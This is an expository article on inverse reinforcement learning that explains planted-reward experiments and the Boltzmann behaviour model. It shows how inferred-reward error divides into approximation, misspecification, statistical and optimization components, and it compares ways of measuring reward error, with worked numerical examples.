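# Planted-reward experiments: measuring where reward inference goes wrong

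## Reward inference and why a reward is planted

Reward inference is the problem of working out what an agent wants from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, which is a number attached to each thing that can happen, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Machine-learning researchers call reward inference inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it reverses this process, recovering the reward from the behaviour. Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 1998, though R. E. Kalman had posed essentially the same question in control theory in 1964, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Economists also study a version of the problem. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) gives the example of a labour economist who watches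 workers choose between job offers and wants to recover the utility function behind their choices.

An inferred reward can guide action when the environment responds differently or the agent starts somewhere else, whereas a copy of the behaviour is tied to the circumstances in which it was recorded. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give this as the reason to infer a reward. They also warn that in some new environments a small difference between the inferred reward and the true one leads to a large difference in behaviour.

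It therefore matters how far reward inference goes wrong, and why, and a planted-reward experiment is a way to find out. The experimenter invents an agent, called the synthetic demonstrator, and writes both its reward and the rule it uses to choose actions. The experimenter then gives an inference method only the agent's behaviour and compares the reward it infers with the planted one.

### Environments, policies and planners

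Most of this work describes the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions it can take, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action. Each state and action also has a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

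The standard toy case is a gridworld. In the one Bajgar and colleagues used in 2026, the states are the 64 squares of an 8 × 8 grid, and the agent can stay put or move in one of four directions. A random action replaces the chosen one with probability 0.1. Each square has its own reward, and γ is 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. An optimal policy is one that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. A demonstration is a record of an agent following some policy, usually a list of states and the action taken in each. The list doesn't include rewards, and Kang says this omission is what makes the problem inverse.

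A planner computes a policy from a reward and a model of the world, as Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) define it in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. The policy need not be good. One of their synthetic agents plans only a few steps ahead, so it heads for a nearby reward and misses a larger one further away. A demonstrator's decision rule is the way it actually turns its reward into actions, whether well or badly.

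Planning usually goes by way of a quantity written Q. For a state s and an action a, Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a now and acts optimally ever after. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

In this equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Because Q appears on both sides, the equation doesn't give Q directly. Value iteration finds it by repetition. It starts from any guess at Q, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the new guess, and repeats until the values stop changing.

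### The Boltzmann model

If demonstrators always took the best action, a single slip would rule out the true reward. Inference methods therefore need a behaviour model that allows for mistakes, the behaviour model being the decision rule that the method assumes the demonstrator follows. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, also known as noisy rationality:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

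The demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's Q-value. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, the demonstrator picks each half the time at β = 0. It picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 88% of the time at β = 2. At β = 10, it picks the worse one about once in 22,000 choices.

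Only the differences between Q-values in a state matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Under this model, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, so the frequency of mistakes is evidence of how much the demonstrator cares. The scale of the reward can't be separated from β, because doubling every reward and halving β produces exactly the same behaviour. According to Bajgar and colleagues, most current Bayesian methods rely on the designer to supply β.

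Two explanations for the randomness are common. Economists assume that each option carries a temporary shock that the agent sees and the observer does not. Machine-learning researchers assume that the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Kang proves that the two assumptions give identical choice probabilities when the shocks and the bonus are suitably scaled, so no amount of recorded behaviour could distinguish them.

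However, the label covers more than one formula, so two papers that both describe Boltzmann demonstrators may plant slightly different decision rules. In the version above, Q is calculated as if the demonstrator will act perfectly from the next step on, which a noisy demonstrator will not do. The version in Kang's lecture note replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth function, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so that Q accounts for the later randomness. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) instead replaces the maximum with a weighted average of the action values.

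### From behaviour back to a reward

The Boltzmann model predicts behaviour from a reward. Inference uses the model in reverse, comparing candidate rewards and favouring those under which the recorded actions were probable. The likelihood of the data under a candidate reward is the product of the model's probabilities for all the recorded actions. The transition probabilities do not depend on the reward, so they drop out of the comparison.

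For example, a demonstrator comes to the same fork four times and goes left three times. Nothing follows the choice, so Q is the reward at the end of the path. Candidate A puts a reward of 1 on the left and 0 on the right, and candidate B does the reverse. With β = 2, the likelihood under A is 0.88³ × 0.12, or about 0.081, and under B it is 0.12³ × 0.88, or about 0.0015. The observed choices are therefore about 55 times as likely under A as under B.

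Maximum likelihood returns the single reward that makes the data most probable. In practice, as Hong and colleagues describe it, the method adjusts the parameters of a reward function to minimize the average of −log P(a | s) over the recorded pairs. If the reward gap at the fork can take any value, the best fit is the gap at which the model goes left with probability 3/4, which is about 0.55 for β = 2.

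Bayesian inference gives every candidate reward a probability instead of selecting just one. It starts from a prior, which is each candidate's probability before any data, multiplies it by the likelihood, and rescales the results to sum to one, giving the posterior. If A and B had equal prior probabilities, A's posterior probability is 98%. A posterior is useful because several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well, and because a few demonstrations leave much uncertainty even when they can't. Someone who needs a single reward to act on can take the posterior mean. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) cites a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir that optimizing for the mean minimizes the expected loss of the resulting policy.

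Both procedures depend on the behaviour model. If the method had assumed β = 0.5 at the fork, the same four choices would leave A with a probability of only 73%, and the maximum-likelihood gap would be 2.2, four times as large. Hong and colleagues therefore use separate symbols throughout their analysis for the policy that produced the demonstrations and the policy the learner assumes.

### Why large environments force approximation

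The fork required no planning. In a full MDP, the likelihood depends on Q, and each candidate reward has its own Q, so evaluating each candidate means solving a new planning problem. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop in the older Bayesian algorithms: propose a reward, plan to obtain Q, use Q to compute the likelihood, accept or reject the proposal, and repeat. One run may repeat this loop thousands of times. Maximum likelihood has the same nested structure, with value iteration inside a search over rewards.

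Kang works out how much computation the inner part takes. Each sweep of value iteration takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions, and the closer γ is to 1, the more sweeps it takes. The main difficulty is the number of states. If the state consists of continuous quantities such as position and speed, and the researcher divides each into ten steps, three quantities make a thousand states and eight make a hundred million.

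Several shortcuts exist. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the policy for the last candidate is usually a good starting point for the next one, so a few more steps of planning may be enough. The 2024 paper by Bajgar and colleagues proposes Q-values and computes the reward from them with the Bellman equation. This takes one step, whereas computing Q-values from a reward takes a whole planning run. Their 2026 method does the same, but fits a Gaussian distribution to the Q-values instead of drawing samples from the exact posterior. The maximum of several Gaussian quantities is not Gaussian, so the method also has to approximate the maximum in the Bellman equation. Shah and colleagues replaced the exact planner with a neural network trained to behave like one.

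With any of these in place, an inferred reward can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the demonstrator or the amount of data.

### Planting the reward

With ordinary human data, an experimenter cannot tell a wrong inference from a right one, or trace an error to its cause, because a person's true reward is not recorded anywhere. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, but a method that assumes noisy rationality cannot distinguish this from the opposite case, in which the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Asking people what they want does not solve the problem. Chan and colleagues point out that even if subjects supplied pairs of behaviour and reward, the experimenters would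 have to get those rewards from assumptions about the subjects' biases or from self-reports, either of which could be wrong. Experimenters also cannot assign a bias to a person, since people show a mixture of biases, some not yet discovered. Chan and colleagues simulate the demonstrator for these reasons. The case for doing so is stronger because even unlimited data on behaviour is compatible with any reward if the decision rule is left open.

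The planted-reward experiment supplies what is missing. Its steps differ little from paper to paper, and the gridworld study of 2026 by Bajgar and colleagues follows all of them:

1. Draw an environment and a reward. Each square of the grid gets a random reward from a normal distribution centred on −1. Some squares, among them the tenth with the highest rewards, end the episode.
2. Fix the decision rule. Value iteration gives Q, and the demonstrator acts on it by the Boltzmann rule with β = 2.
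3. Generate behaviour. The demonstrator produces five trajectories of at most five steps, so the data cover no more than 25 of the 64 squares.
4. Run the inference method on the recorded states and actions, with the reward withheld.
5. Compare the result with the planted reward. One way is to compute a policy from the inferred reward and see how much of the planted reward it collects.
6. Repeat with fresh random draws, or seeds, so that one lucky grid does not decide the outcome. Bajgar and colleagues used 100 grids.
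7. Change one factor, leave the rest alone, and run everything again.

The last step lets a researcher identify causes. In the main gridworld experiment, the inference method received the demonstrator's true β, and its prior was the distribution that had produced the rewards, so a wrong behaviour model could not have caused the remaining error. In a supplementary experiment, the same researchers deliberately varied the assumed β separately from the true one. They used four values, ranging from random to optimal behaviour, and tested every pairing of true and assumed β with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations and over 30 seeds. When two runs differ only in the assumed β, a consistent difference in their results is the effect of that assumption.

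Chan and colleagues went further in ruling out other causes. They used exact inference to separate difficulty caused by a poor inference algorithm from difficulty caused by an irrational demonstrator. Their 20 random environments each had only ten states and two actions, and the planted reward consisted of three numbers with four possible values each, giving 64 candidates. At that size, value iteration can run for every candidate and Bayes' rule needs no approximation.

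That option disappears as the environment grows. When Chan and colleagues moved to a simulated driving task with continuous states and actions, they could no longer plan exactly and used a controller that looks a limited number of steps ahead. They also had to approximate the posterior from samples. Comparing an answer with the planted reward still shows how far off it is. But the error could come from too few demonstrations, an inexact planner, too narrow a set of candidate rewards, a search that stopped early, or a wrong behaviour model, and the comparison alone does not show how much each contributes.

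## The four components of error and how they are separated

The experimenter divides the total error among its sources by working out what the method would have returned if some of its parts had been free of error. These intermediate answers form a sequence from the planted reward to the returned one, and each step adds one source of error.

### The chain of estimates

Let θ stand for the numbers that specify a reward, and θ* for the planted reward. Four more rewards complete the chain:

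1. θ′ is the best reward in the reward class when the method uses the demonstrator's true decision rule and has unlimited data.
2. θ† is the pseudo-true reward. The reward class is the same and the data are still unlimited, but the method now uses its assumed behaviour model.
3. θ̂ is the exact solution of the fitting problem on the n demonstrations that the experimenter recorded.
4. θ̃ is the reward that the optimizer returned.

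For a maximum-likelihood method, the best reward is the one that gives the demonstrator's actions the highest average log-probability. Writing p for the true decision rule and q for the assumed behaviour model, the three intermediate rewards are:

θ′ = the θ in the class that maximizes E[log p(a | s, θ)]

θ† = the θ in the class that maximizes E[log q(a | s, θ)]

θ̂ = the θ in the class that maximizes (1/n) Σᵢ log q(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ)

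E is the average over the states the demonstrator visits and the actions it takes there. The total error is then the sum of four differences:

θ̃ − θ* = (θ′ − θ*) + (θ† − θ′) + (θ̂ − θ†) + (θ̃ − θ̂)

From left to right, the four differences are the approximation, misspecification, statistical and optimization errors. The equation holds because each intermediate reward is added once and subtracted once. It would hold for any three intermediate rewards, so the algebra alone does not identify any causes. The four differences are meaningful because neighbouring rewards in the chain differ in only one ingredient.

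The first two intermediate rewards require unlimited data, but in a small environment the experimenter can compute the average E directly. The experimenter wrote the demonstrator and has its policy, so they can use exact probabilities in place of recorded frequencies.

The chain also needs a single best reward at each link, but when different rewards produce the same behaviour, many of them tie for best. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rule out ties by assuming that the fitting loss curves upward in every direction. Where that assumption fails, they discard the directions in which the reward can change without changing behaviour and compare only what is left. Without some such rule, an arbitrary choice among tied rewards would be counted as error in one of the four components.

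### An example with two actions

A demonstrator chooses repeatedly between two actions, and the choice has no later consequences. The reward is then a single number θ, the better action's reward minus the other's. Under the Boltzmann model, the demonstrator picks the better action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)).

The experimenter plants θ* = 2 and gives the demonstrator β = 0.5, so βθ* is 1 and the demonstrator picks the better action 73.1% of the time. The inference method assumes β = 1, and its reward class allows no θ above 1.8. In 100 recorded choices, the demonstrator happens to pick the better action 78 times. The optimizer starts from θ = 0 and stops early, at θ = 0.9.

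| Reward | What changes at this link | Value | Step | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ* | (planted reward) | 2 | | |
| θ′ | The class stops at 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.2 | approximation |
| θ† | The method assumes β = 1 | 1 | −0.8 | misspecification |
| θ̂ | The data are 100 choices | 1.27 | +0.27 | statistical |
| θ̃ | The optimizer stops early | 0.9 | −0.37 | optimization |

With the true β, the method would return 2 if the class allowed it, and the nearest allowed value is 1.8. With β = 1, the pseudo-true reward is θ = 1, the only value that predicts 73.1%. The sizes of these two steps depend on their order, since the cap has no effect when β = 1. The sample gives 1.27 because that is the value that predicts 78% when β = 1. Such a sample is ordinary, since the count of better choices has a mean of 73.1 and a standard deviation of about 4.4. The four steps add up to −1.1, the difference between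 0.9 and 2.

To measure the steps, the experimenter works backwards, making one exact substitution at a time. Running the optimizer to the end moves the answer from 0.9 to 1.27. Replacing the 100 choices with the demonstrator's exact probabilities then moves it to 1, correcting β moves it to 1.8, and removing the cap moves it to 2. With a human demonstrator, the experimenter can make only the first substitution, because the others require the person's policy, decision rule or reward.

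### Why the sum becomes an upper bound

The signed differences add up exactly, but researchers usually report an error as a distance, which has no sign. The four steps have lengths of 0.2, 0.8, 0.27 and 0.37, which add up to 1.64, while the returned reward is only 1.1 from the planted one. The totals differ because the statistical step went up and the other three went down, so they partly cancelled out. More cancellation is possible when a reward has many numbers, because the steps can point in many directions. The triangle inequality guarantees only that the total distance is no greater than the sum of the four distances.

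A percentage share of the error therefore depends on which total it is measured against. In the example, the misspecification step is 73% of the net error but 49% of the summed lengths.

Removing one component can also make the result worse. An exact optimizer on these 100 choices would return 1.27, which is 0.73 from the planted reward. With unlimited data it would return 1, which is 1 away. The extra data remove a statistical error that happened to partly offset the error from the wrong β.

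Squared distances, which are common in theory and in practice, don't satisfy even the simple bound. The squares of the four steps add up to 0.89, but the square of the total is 1.21. An inequality for squares needs an extra factor, as in (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², so bounds on squared errors often include factors of 2 and 4.

### The split in learning theory

Three of the four components have older counterparts in the theory of prediction. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) divides the error of a learned predictor into approximation, estimation and optimization error. These correspond to the three successive steps between four predictors: the best possible one, the best one in the family the learner can choose from, the one in that family that fits the training data best, and the one an algorithm returns when it stops within some tolerance of the best fit. Estimation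 error is what planted-reward work can call statistical error.

According to Bottou and Bousquet, a larger family lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error, and more examples lower the estimation error. A looser tolerance raises the optimization error but reduces computing time. They argue that optimizing with great accuracy is unnecessary because the loss on the training data only approximates the loss that matters. They call a problem small-scale if it is limited by the number of examples, in which case the learner can make the optimization error insignificant. The ten-state environments in which Chan and colleagues used exact inference are small-scale in this sense.

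Their split is a sum of differences in expected loss, which is a single number, so they need no triangle inequality. But loss measures how well a model predicts, and a reward that predicts behaviour well can still be far from the planted one. In the two-action example, θ = 1 predicts the demonstrator perfectly, so the approximation error in their sense is zero. The expected loss is 0.0066 above the minimum at the exact fit of 1.27 and 0.0010 above it at the optimizer's answer of 0.9. Stopping early reduced the expected loss, because 0.9 is closer than 1.27 to the best-predicting value of 1, but it also moved the answer 0.37 further from the planted reward.

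Separating the last two components requires θ̂, which an experimenter cannot always obtain. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare maximum likelihood with a second fitting method, min-max IRL. Min-max IRL selects the reward under which the recorded behaviour falls least short of the best achievable score, where the score includes a bonus for varied choices. They prove that the two methods are equivalent with unlimited data and therefore have the same pseudo-true reward. With finite data, the methods can differ if the environment's transitions are random. In that case the min-max problem is still convex, but the maximum-likelihood problem is nonconvex in general, so an optimizer can settle at a point that is not the best fit.

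If an experimenter using maximum likelihood in such an environment treats a converged run as the exact solution, they may count some optimization error as statistical error. Restarting the optimizer from many points reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

### The pseudo-true reward

The fourth component comes from statistics. Classical results on maximum likelihood assume that the process that produced the data belongs to the family of models being fitted. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked what happens when it does not. Under suitable conditions, the estimate still converges to a limit as the data grow, but that limit may not be the value the researcher wants. White credits Berk and Huber with raising the question independently, Berk in a Bayesian setting and Huber in a classical one.

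Statisticians call the limit the pseudo-true value. It is the parameter whose model has the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true process. The KL divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. It is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as Q gives less probability to what happens under P. Maximizing average log-probability also minimizes this divergence, because the two sum to a term that does not involve θ.

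A larger sample therefore narrows a method's uncertainty around the pseudo-true reward, whether or not that is the planted reward. In the example, the standard error of the estimate from 100 choices is about 0.24, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, which includes the pseudo-true value of 1 but not the planted value of 2. With 10,000 choices, the interval would be about a tenth as wide and would still lie around 1. A Bayesian posterior usually also concentrates on the pseudo-true reward, given enough data. Even the interval's width can be wrong, since White showed that the standard statistical tests are invalid when the model is misspecified, and derived replacements for them.

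When the assumed β is wrong, the pseudo-true reward is the planted reward multiplied by the true β and divided by the assumed one, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) shows. This is because only the product of β and the reward affects behaviour. In the example, the factor is 0.5 / 1, so a planted reward of 2 gives a pseudo-true reward of 1. The formula holds only if the reward class contains the rescaled reward.

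They then split the loss from acting on the inferred reward in a new environment into an estimation term and a misspecification term. The estimation results apply to the rescaled reward. Extending them to the true reward adds a loss equal, up to a constant factor, to what the demonstrator itself loses by not behaving as assumed. More demonstrations do not remove this added loss. The result requires the demonstrator to behave, in every environment, as if it were pursuing a single reward close to its true one, which many biased demonstrators would not do.

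For those demonstrators, the pseudo-true reward can depend on where the data come from. Reward inference models actions given states, and Vuong's *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* extends White's analysis to such conditional models.

Suppose a demonstrator meets two forks. At the first, the better path is worth θ more than the other, and at the second it is worth 2θ more. The demonstrator ignores the stakes and takes the better path 80% of the time at both. A method that assumes β = 1 will infer θ = 1.39 from visits to the first fork alone, θ = 0.69 from visits to the second alone, and a value in between from a mixture of the two. The demonstrator, its reward and the behaviour model are the same in all three cases, so an experimenter who reports a misspecification error also has to report the distribution of states in the demonstrations.

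### A bound with terms for misspecification, sample size and the optimizer

In Appendix F of their paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound in which most of these components appear together. It limits the distance between two probability distributions over trajectories, which are complete records of states and actions. P₀ is the demonstrator's distribution, and P̂ is the distribution that the fitted model predicts. The measure is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√p − √q)² over all trajectories, where p and q are the probabilities of a trajectory under the two distributions. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 2, when they have no trajectory in common. With probability at least 1 − δ,

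D²(P₀, P̂) ≤ 4 KL(P₀, P⋆) + 2(1 + log B) log(2/δ) / n + [4 log(2N(ε)/δ) / n + 4ε] + 2ε_opt

The first term measures misspecification. P⋆ is a fixed member of the model class, ideally one close to the demonstrator. The term is zero if some model in the class reproduces the demonstrator exactly.

The second and third terms depend on n, the number of whole trajectories in the sample. B is the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under P₀ and its probability under P⋆. If the demonstrator can produce a trajectory that has zero probability under P⋆, B is infinite and this form of the bound is useless. N(ε) measures the size of the model class as the number of representative models needed so that, for every model in the class, some representative gives each trajectory at least e^(−ε) times the probability that the model gives it. The bound holds for any ε, so one picks the value that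 makes the bracket smallest.

The last term, ε_opt, allows for optimizer error. It is the amount by which the returned model's average negative log-likelihood on the data may exceed the lowest value in the class.

The proof follows a chain much like the one for rewards:

1. Replace the returned model with a nearby representative. This costs a multiple of ε and brings in the factor of 2 for squared distances.
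2. Show that, with high probability, the recorded data do not flatter any of the N(ε) representatives by much. More representatives make this harder, and more data make it easier.
3. Compare the returned model's fit with that of P⋆. It can be worse by at most ε_opt, because the optimizer came that close to the best fit in the class.
4. Compare the fit of P⋆ with that of the true distribution P₀. The gap depends on how far apart the two are, which gives the misspecification term.

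The bound is very loose in the two-action example. Each choice counts as a one-step trajectory, rewards may range from −1.8 to 1.8, and δ is 0.05. The misspecification term is zero because θ = 1 reproduces the demonstrator. The optimizer's answer of 0.9 has an average loss 0.012 above the best fit, so the last term is about 0.02. The two sample-size terms total about 0.47, so the bound is 0.49. The actual squared distance between the demonstrator's 73.1% and the returned model's 71.1% is about 0.0005.

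A gap this large is normal for a guarantee that has to cover every demonstrator and almost every sample, but it means that the terms do not measure the four components. Someone who read them as shares of the error would attribute 95% to sample size and none to misspecification, even though the wrong β causes the largest step in this example.

The bound also concerns behaviour, and in the example the predicted behaviour is almost exactly right even though the inferred reward is 55% too low. Elsewhere in the paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the error in the reward's parameters for min-max IRL. This second bound is on the distance from the pseudo-true reward, the solution with unlimited data, so it covers only the statistical error.

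### Separating a poor reward class from a wrong behaviour model

When Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour apply the bound to reward inference, the model class is the set of policies that follow from the allowed rewards under one fixed behaviour model. They call a problem well-specified if one of these policies reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, and misspecified otherwise. The misspecification term can therefore be large because the reward class lacks the right reward, because the demonstrator doesn't follow the behaviour model, or both. Combining these causes in one term suits their purposes, since they don't generally assume that any reward in the class explains the demonstrator.

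Two synthetic demonstrators show what the merger hides. In both cases, the method assumes β = 1 and its reward class stops at 1.

- The first demonstrator has a planted reward of 2 and β = 1, so the behaviour model is correct and the class is too small.
- The second has a planted reward of 0.5 and β = 4, so the class contains the planted reward and the behaviour model is wrong.

In both cases βθ* is 2, so both demonstrators pick the better action 88% of the time. The method returns a reward of 1 for both, because that is the allowed reward whose prediction is closest to 88%. The KL divergence between the demonstrator and the best model is 0.067 in both cases, so the bound has the same misspecification term. The two cases can't be distinguished from choices alone, however many are observed. But the returned reward is too low by 1 in the first case, entirely because of approximation error,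 and too high by 0.5 in the second, entirely because of misspecification error.

The experimenter who planted the rewards can see this difference and test for its cause. Putting in the true β changes nothing for the first demonstrator and lowers the answer for the second to 0.5. Removing the cap instead raises the answer to 2 for both, which is correct for the first demonstrator but triples the error for the second, from 0.5 to 1.5. The misspecification term falls to zero in both cases because the model now predicts 88% exactly. A researcher without planted rewards would see the same improvement in fit both times and would have no sign that the second estimate had become worse.

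The original two-action example shows the same issue in another form. A model with θ = 1 and β = 1 reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, so the problem counts as well-specified even though the method uses the wrong β. A good fit to behaviour is therefore not evidence that the misspecification error in the reward is small.

### Is a weak planner an approximation error or a wrong behaviour model?

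A planner that computes poor policies is difficult to classify. If it looks only ten steps ahead, the method in effect fits a model of a demonstrator who does the same. The formula is the same whether the researcher chose the ten-step limit as a theory of the demonstrator or settled for it to save time.

A small calculation shows how to tell the two situations apart. One action gives a reward of θ immediately and at every later step, and the other gives no reward. The discount factor is 0.9, so the full value of the first action is 10θ. Ten sweeps of value iteration, starting from zero, count only the first ten rewards and give 6.51θ. The planted value of θ is 0.2, β is 1 for both the demonstrator and the method, and the data are unlimited.

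Suppose first that the demonstrator counts all future payments, while the method's planner stops after ten sweeps. The first action is worth 2 to the demonstrator, who takes it 88% of the time. The method solves 6.51θ = 2 and returns 0.307, about 50% more than the planted reward. With 50 sweeps, it returns 0.201. The error goes away as the planner improves, so it is an approximation error. It belongs to the first step of the chain, with θ′ computed by the planner the method actually uses.

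Suppose the demonstrator counts only ten payments, like the short-sighted agent of Shah and colleagues. The first action seems worth 1.30 to the demonstrator, who takes it 79% of the time. A method with an exact planner solves 10θ = 1.30 and returns 0.130. More sweeps do not help, because the planner is already exact. Cutting the planner back to ten sweeps gives 0.2, the planted reward. This is a misspecification error, and removing it means giving the planner the same flaw as the demonstrator.

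So the answer depends on whether the error disappears when the planner becomes exact or when it comes to match the demonstrator, not on how good the planner is.

Two of the papers use other labels. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) divides the error of an imitating agent into optimization error, finite-sample error and misspecification error, which it defines as the irreducible error that arises when the agent's policy class does not contain the demonstrator's policy. One of its examples is a robot that cannot copy a human's movements exactly because its body is different. This definition suits imitation, where the goal is a policy, but in reward inference the robot might recover the human's reward correctly and still be unable to move like the human. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also say that more computation cannot reduce misspecification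 error. By that standard, a planner that only needs more sweeps is not misspecified, which agrees with the calculation above.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, by contrast, count the planner's shortfall as optimization error. In Appendix H they treat min-max IRL as a game of K rounds, where one player adjusts the reward and the other adjusts the policy in each round. The returned reward's loss exceeds the minimum by no more than the players' combined shortfall divided by K. With suitable algorithms, that shortfall grows more slowly than K, so a longer run brings the reward closer to the exact solution even if the early policies are poor.

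This label fits methods that improve the plan and the reward together, because running the optimizer longer removes both errors. It does not fit a planner whose quality is fixed in advance. For example, if every candidate reward gets ten sweeps, the search can converge fully and still return 0.307.

Using a neural network in place of the planner, as Shah and colleagues did, can produce both kinds of error at once. The network may not reproduce exact planning, and the demonstrator may not plan exactly. An experimenter can separate the two errors in an environment small enough for value iteration. Replacing the network with an exact planner shows how much of the error comes from the network. Then replacing the exact planner with the demonstrator's own decision rule shows how much comes from the behaviour model.

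## How the gap between planted and inferred reward is measured

An exact substitute changes the inferred reward, but the size of the change depends on how the experimenter measures the distance between two rewards. The same wrong value of β can produce a large error on one measure and none on another.

Most of the measures can be compared in a world with two rooms, X and Y. At each step the agent stays where it is or moves to the other room, and γ is 0.5. The planted reward pays 1 for every step that ends in Y. Suppose that one inference method returns a "toll" reward and another returns an "entry" reward:

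| Reward | X to X | X to Y | Y to X | Y to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toll | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Entry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the toll reward, the best policy is to go to Y and stay there, as it is under the planted reward. The entry reward is given only for walking from X to Y, so the best policy under it is to keep walking back and forth between the rooms.

### Parameter distance

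The parameter distance, ‖θ̃ − θ*‖, is the square root of the summed squared differences between the numbers that specify the two rewards. With the four entries in each row as parameters, the toll reward is √26, or about 5.1, from the planted reward. The entry reward is only 1 away, even though it makes the agent keep leaving the rewarded room.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying any reward by a large constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing which policies are better. Conversely, a tiny reward and its negative are very close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

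### Regret and its variants

Regret is the planted reward that an agent loses by acting optimally for the inferred reward. If J(π) is the expected sum of discounted planted rewards under a policy π, π* is optimal for the planted reward and π̃ is optimal for the inferred one, then

regret = J(π*) − J(π̃)

Starting from X, an agent that goes to Y and stays there collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which adds up to 2. An agent that shuttles between X and Y collects reward only every other step, for a total of 1.33. The regret is therefore 0.67 for the entry reward and zero for the toll reward.

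Regret doubles if the experimenter doubles the planted reward. The percentage of maximum reward, 100 × J(π̃) / J(π*), stays the same, and is 67% for the entry reward. But it changes when the experimenter adds a constant to every planted reward, even though doing so has no effect on behaviour here. Adding 10 gives both policies another 20, which raises the percentage to 97%. In a gridworld where most rewards are negative, J(π*) can be zero or negative, which makes the percentage meaningless.

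The inverse learning error adds up the losses from every starting state:

Σₛ |V*(s) − Ṽ(s)|

V*(s) and Ṽ(s) are the planted reward that π* and π̃ collect when starting from state s. Shuttling loses 0.67 when starting from X and 1.33 when starting from Y, and the inverse learning error is the sum of these losses, 2. The sum gives every state equal weight, including states the agent may never reach, and tends to grow with the size of the environment.

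All of these scores need a planner to turn the inferred reward into a policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) warn in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a correct reward will look wrong if the planner fails. This failure happens after inference, so it isn't one of the four components of error. An experimenter who scores with an inexact planner will mix planning error in with those components. In a small environment, value iteration avoids the problem.

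The opposite mistake, where regret is zero even though the inferred reward is wrong, is harder to avoid. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the inferred reward ranks C above B. Suppose the three are worth 10, 9 and 0 to the user, and the inferred reward swaps the values of B and C. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and the regret is zero. If the next environment has no route to A, the agent goes to C instead of B, and the regret is 9.

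Hong and colleagues argue that no bound on the loss of performance can be derived without knowing the test environment, because a new environment may amplify a small disagreement between two rewards. They therefore measure the squared distance between the rewards' parameters, though they admit that rewards may not vary smoothly with their parameters.

This choice makes the measure independent of any one test environment, but it gives no guarantee about regret either. Suppose one path is better than another by 0.01 per step under the planted reward and worse by 0.01 under the inferred reward. The two gaps differ by only 0.02, but at γ = 0.999 an agent that takes the wrong path forever loses 10 in discounted planted reward.

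### Scoring a posterior or a prediction

The posterior log loss scores a Bayesian method by the probability it gives to the planted reward after seeing the data D:

−log P(θ* | D)

Chan and colleagues used 64 equally likely candidate rewards. The log loss is then log 64, or about 4.16, if the posterior is the same as the prior, and zero if the posterior puts all its probability on the planted reward. The loss depends only on the planted reward's probability, so a posterior with 10% on that reward has a loss of 2.30 whether the other 90% is on a nearly identical reward or on its opposite. If the candidates do not include the planted reward, the loss is infinite.

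Predictive accuracy is the share of new observations in which the demonstrator took the action the model considered most probable. A finer measure averages −log q(a | s, θ̃) over those observations. Neither measure uses the planted reward, so researchers can also compute both for human demonstrators. However, a wrong reward can compensate for a wrong behaviour model, so predictive accuracy and reward recovery can rank two methods in opposite orders.

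Low error on test data does not guarantee low regret, even when the data contain the true rewards. Skalse and colleagues explain that a test set can measure a learned reward's accuracy only on the distribution it was drawn from. An agent that optimizes the learned reward visits different states, where that reward may be wrong.

For example, suppose planted rewards are at most 1, and the inferred reward is correct except in one state, where it is 2 instead of 0. If the demonstrator spends one step in 1,000 there, the average error on its data is 0.002. But an agent that maximizes the inferred reward will enter that state and stay there if it can, and from then on it collects no planted reward.

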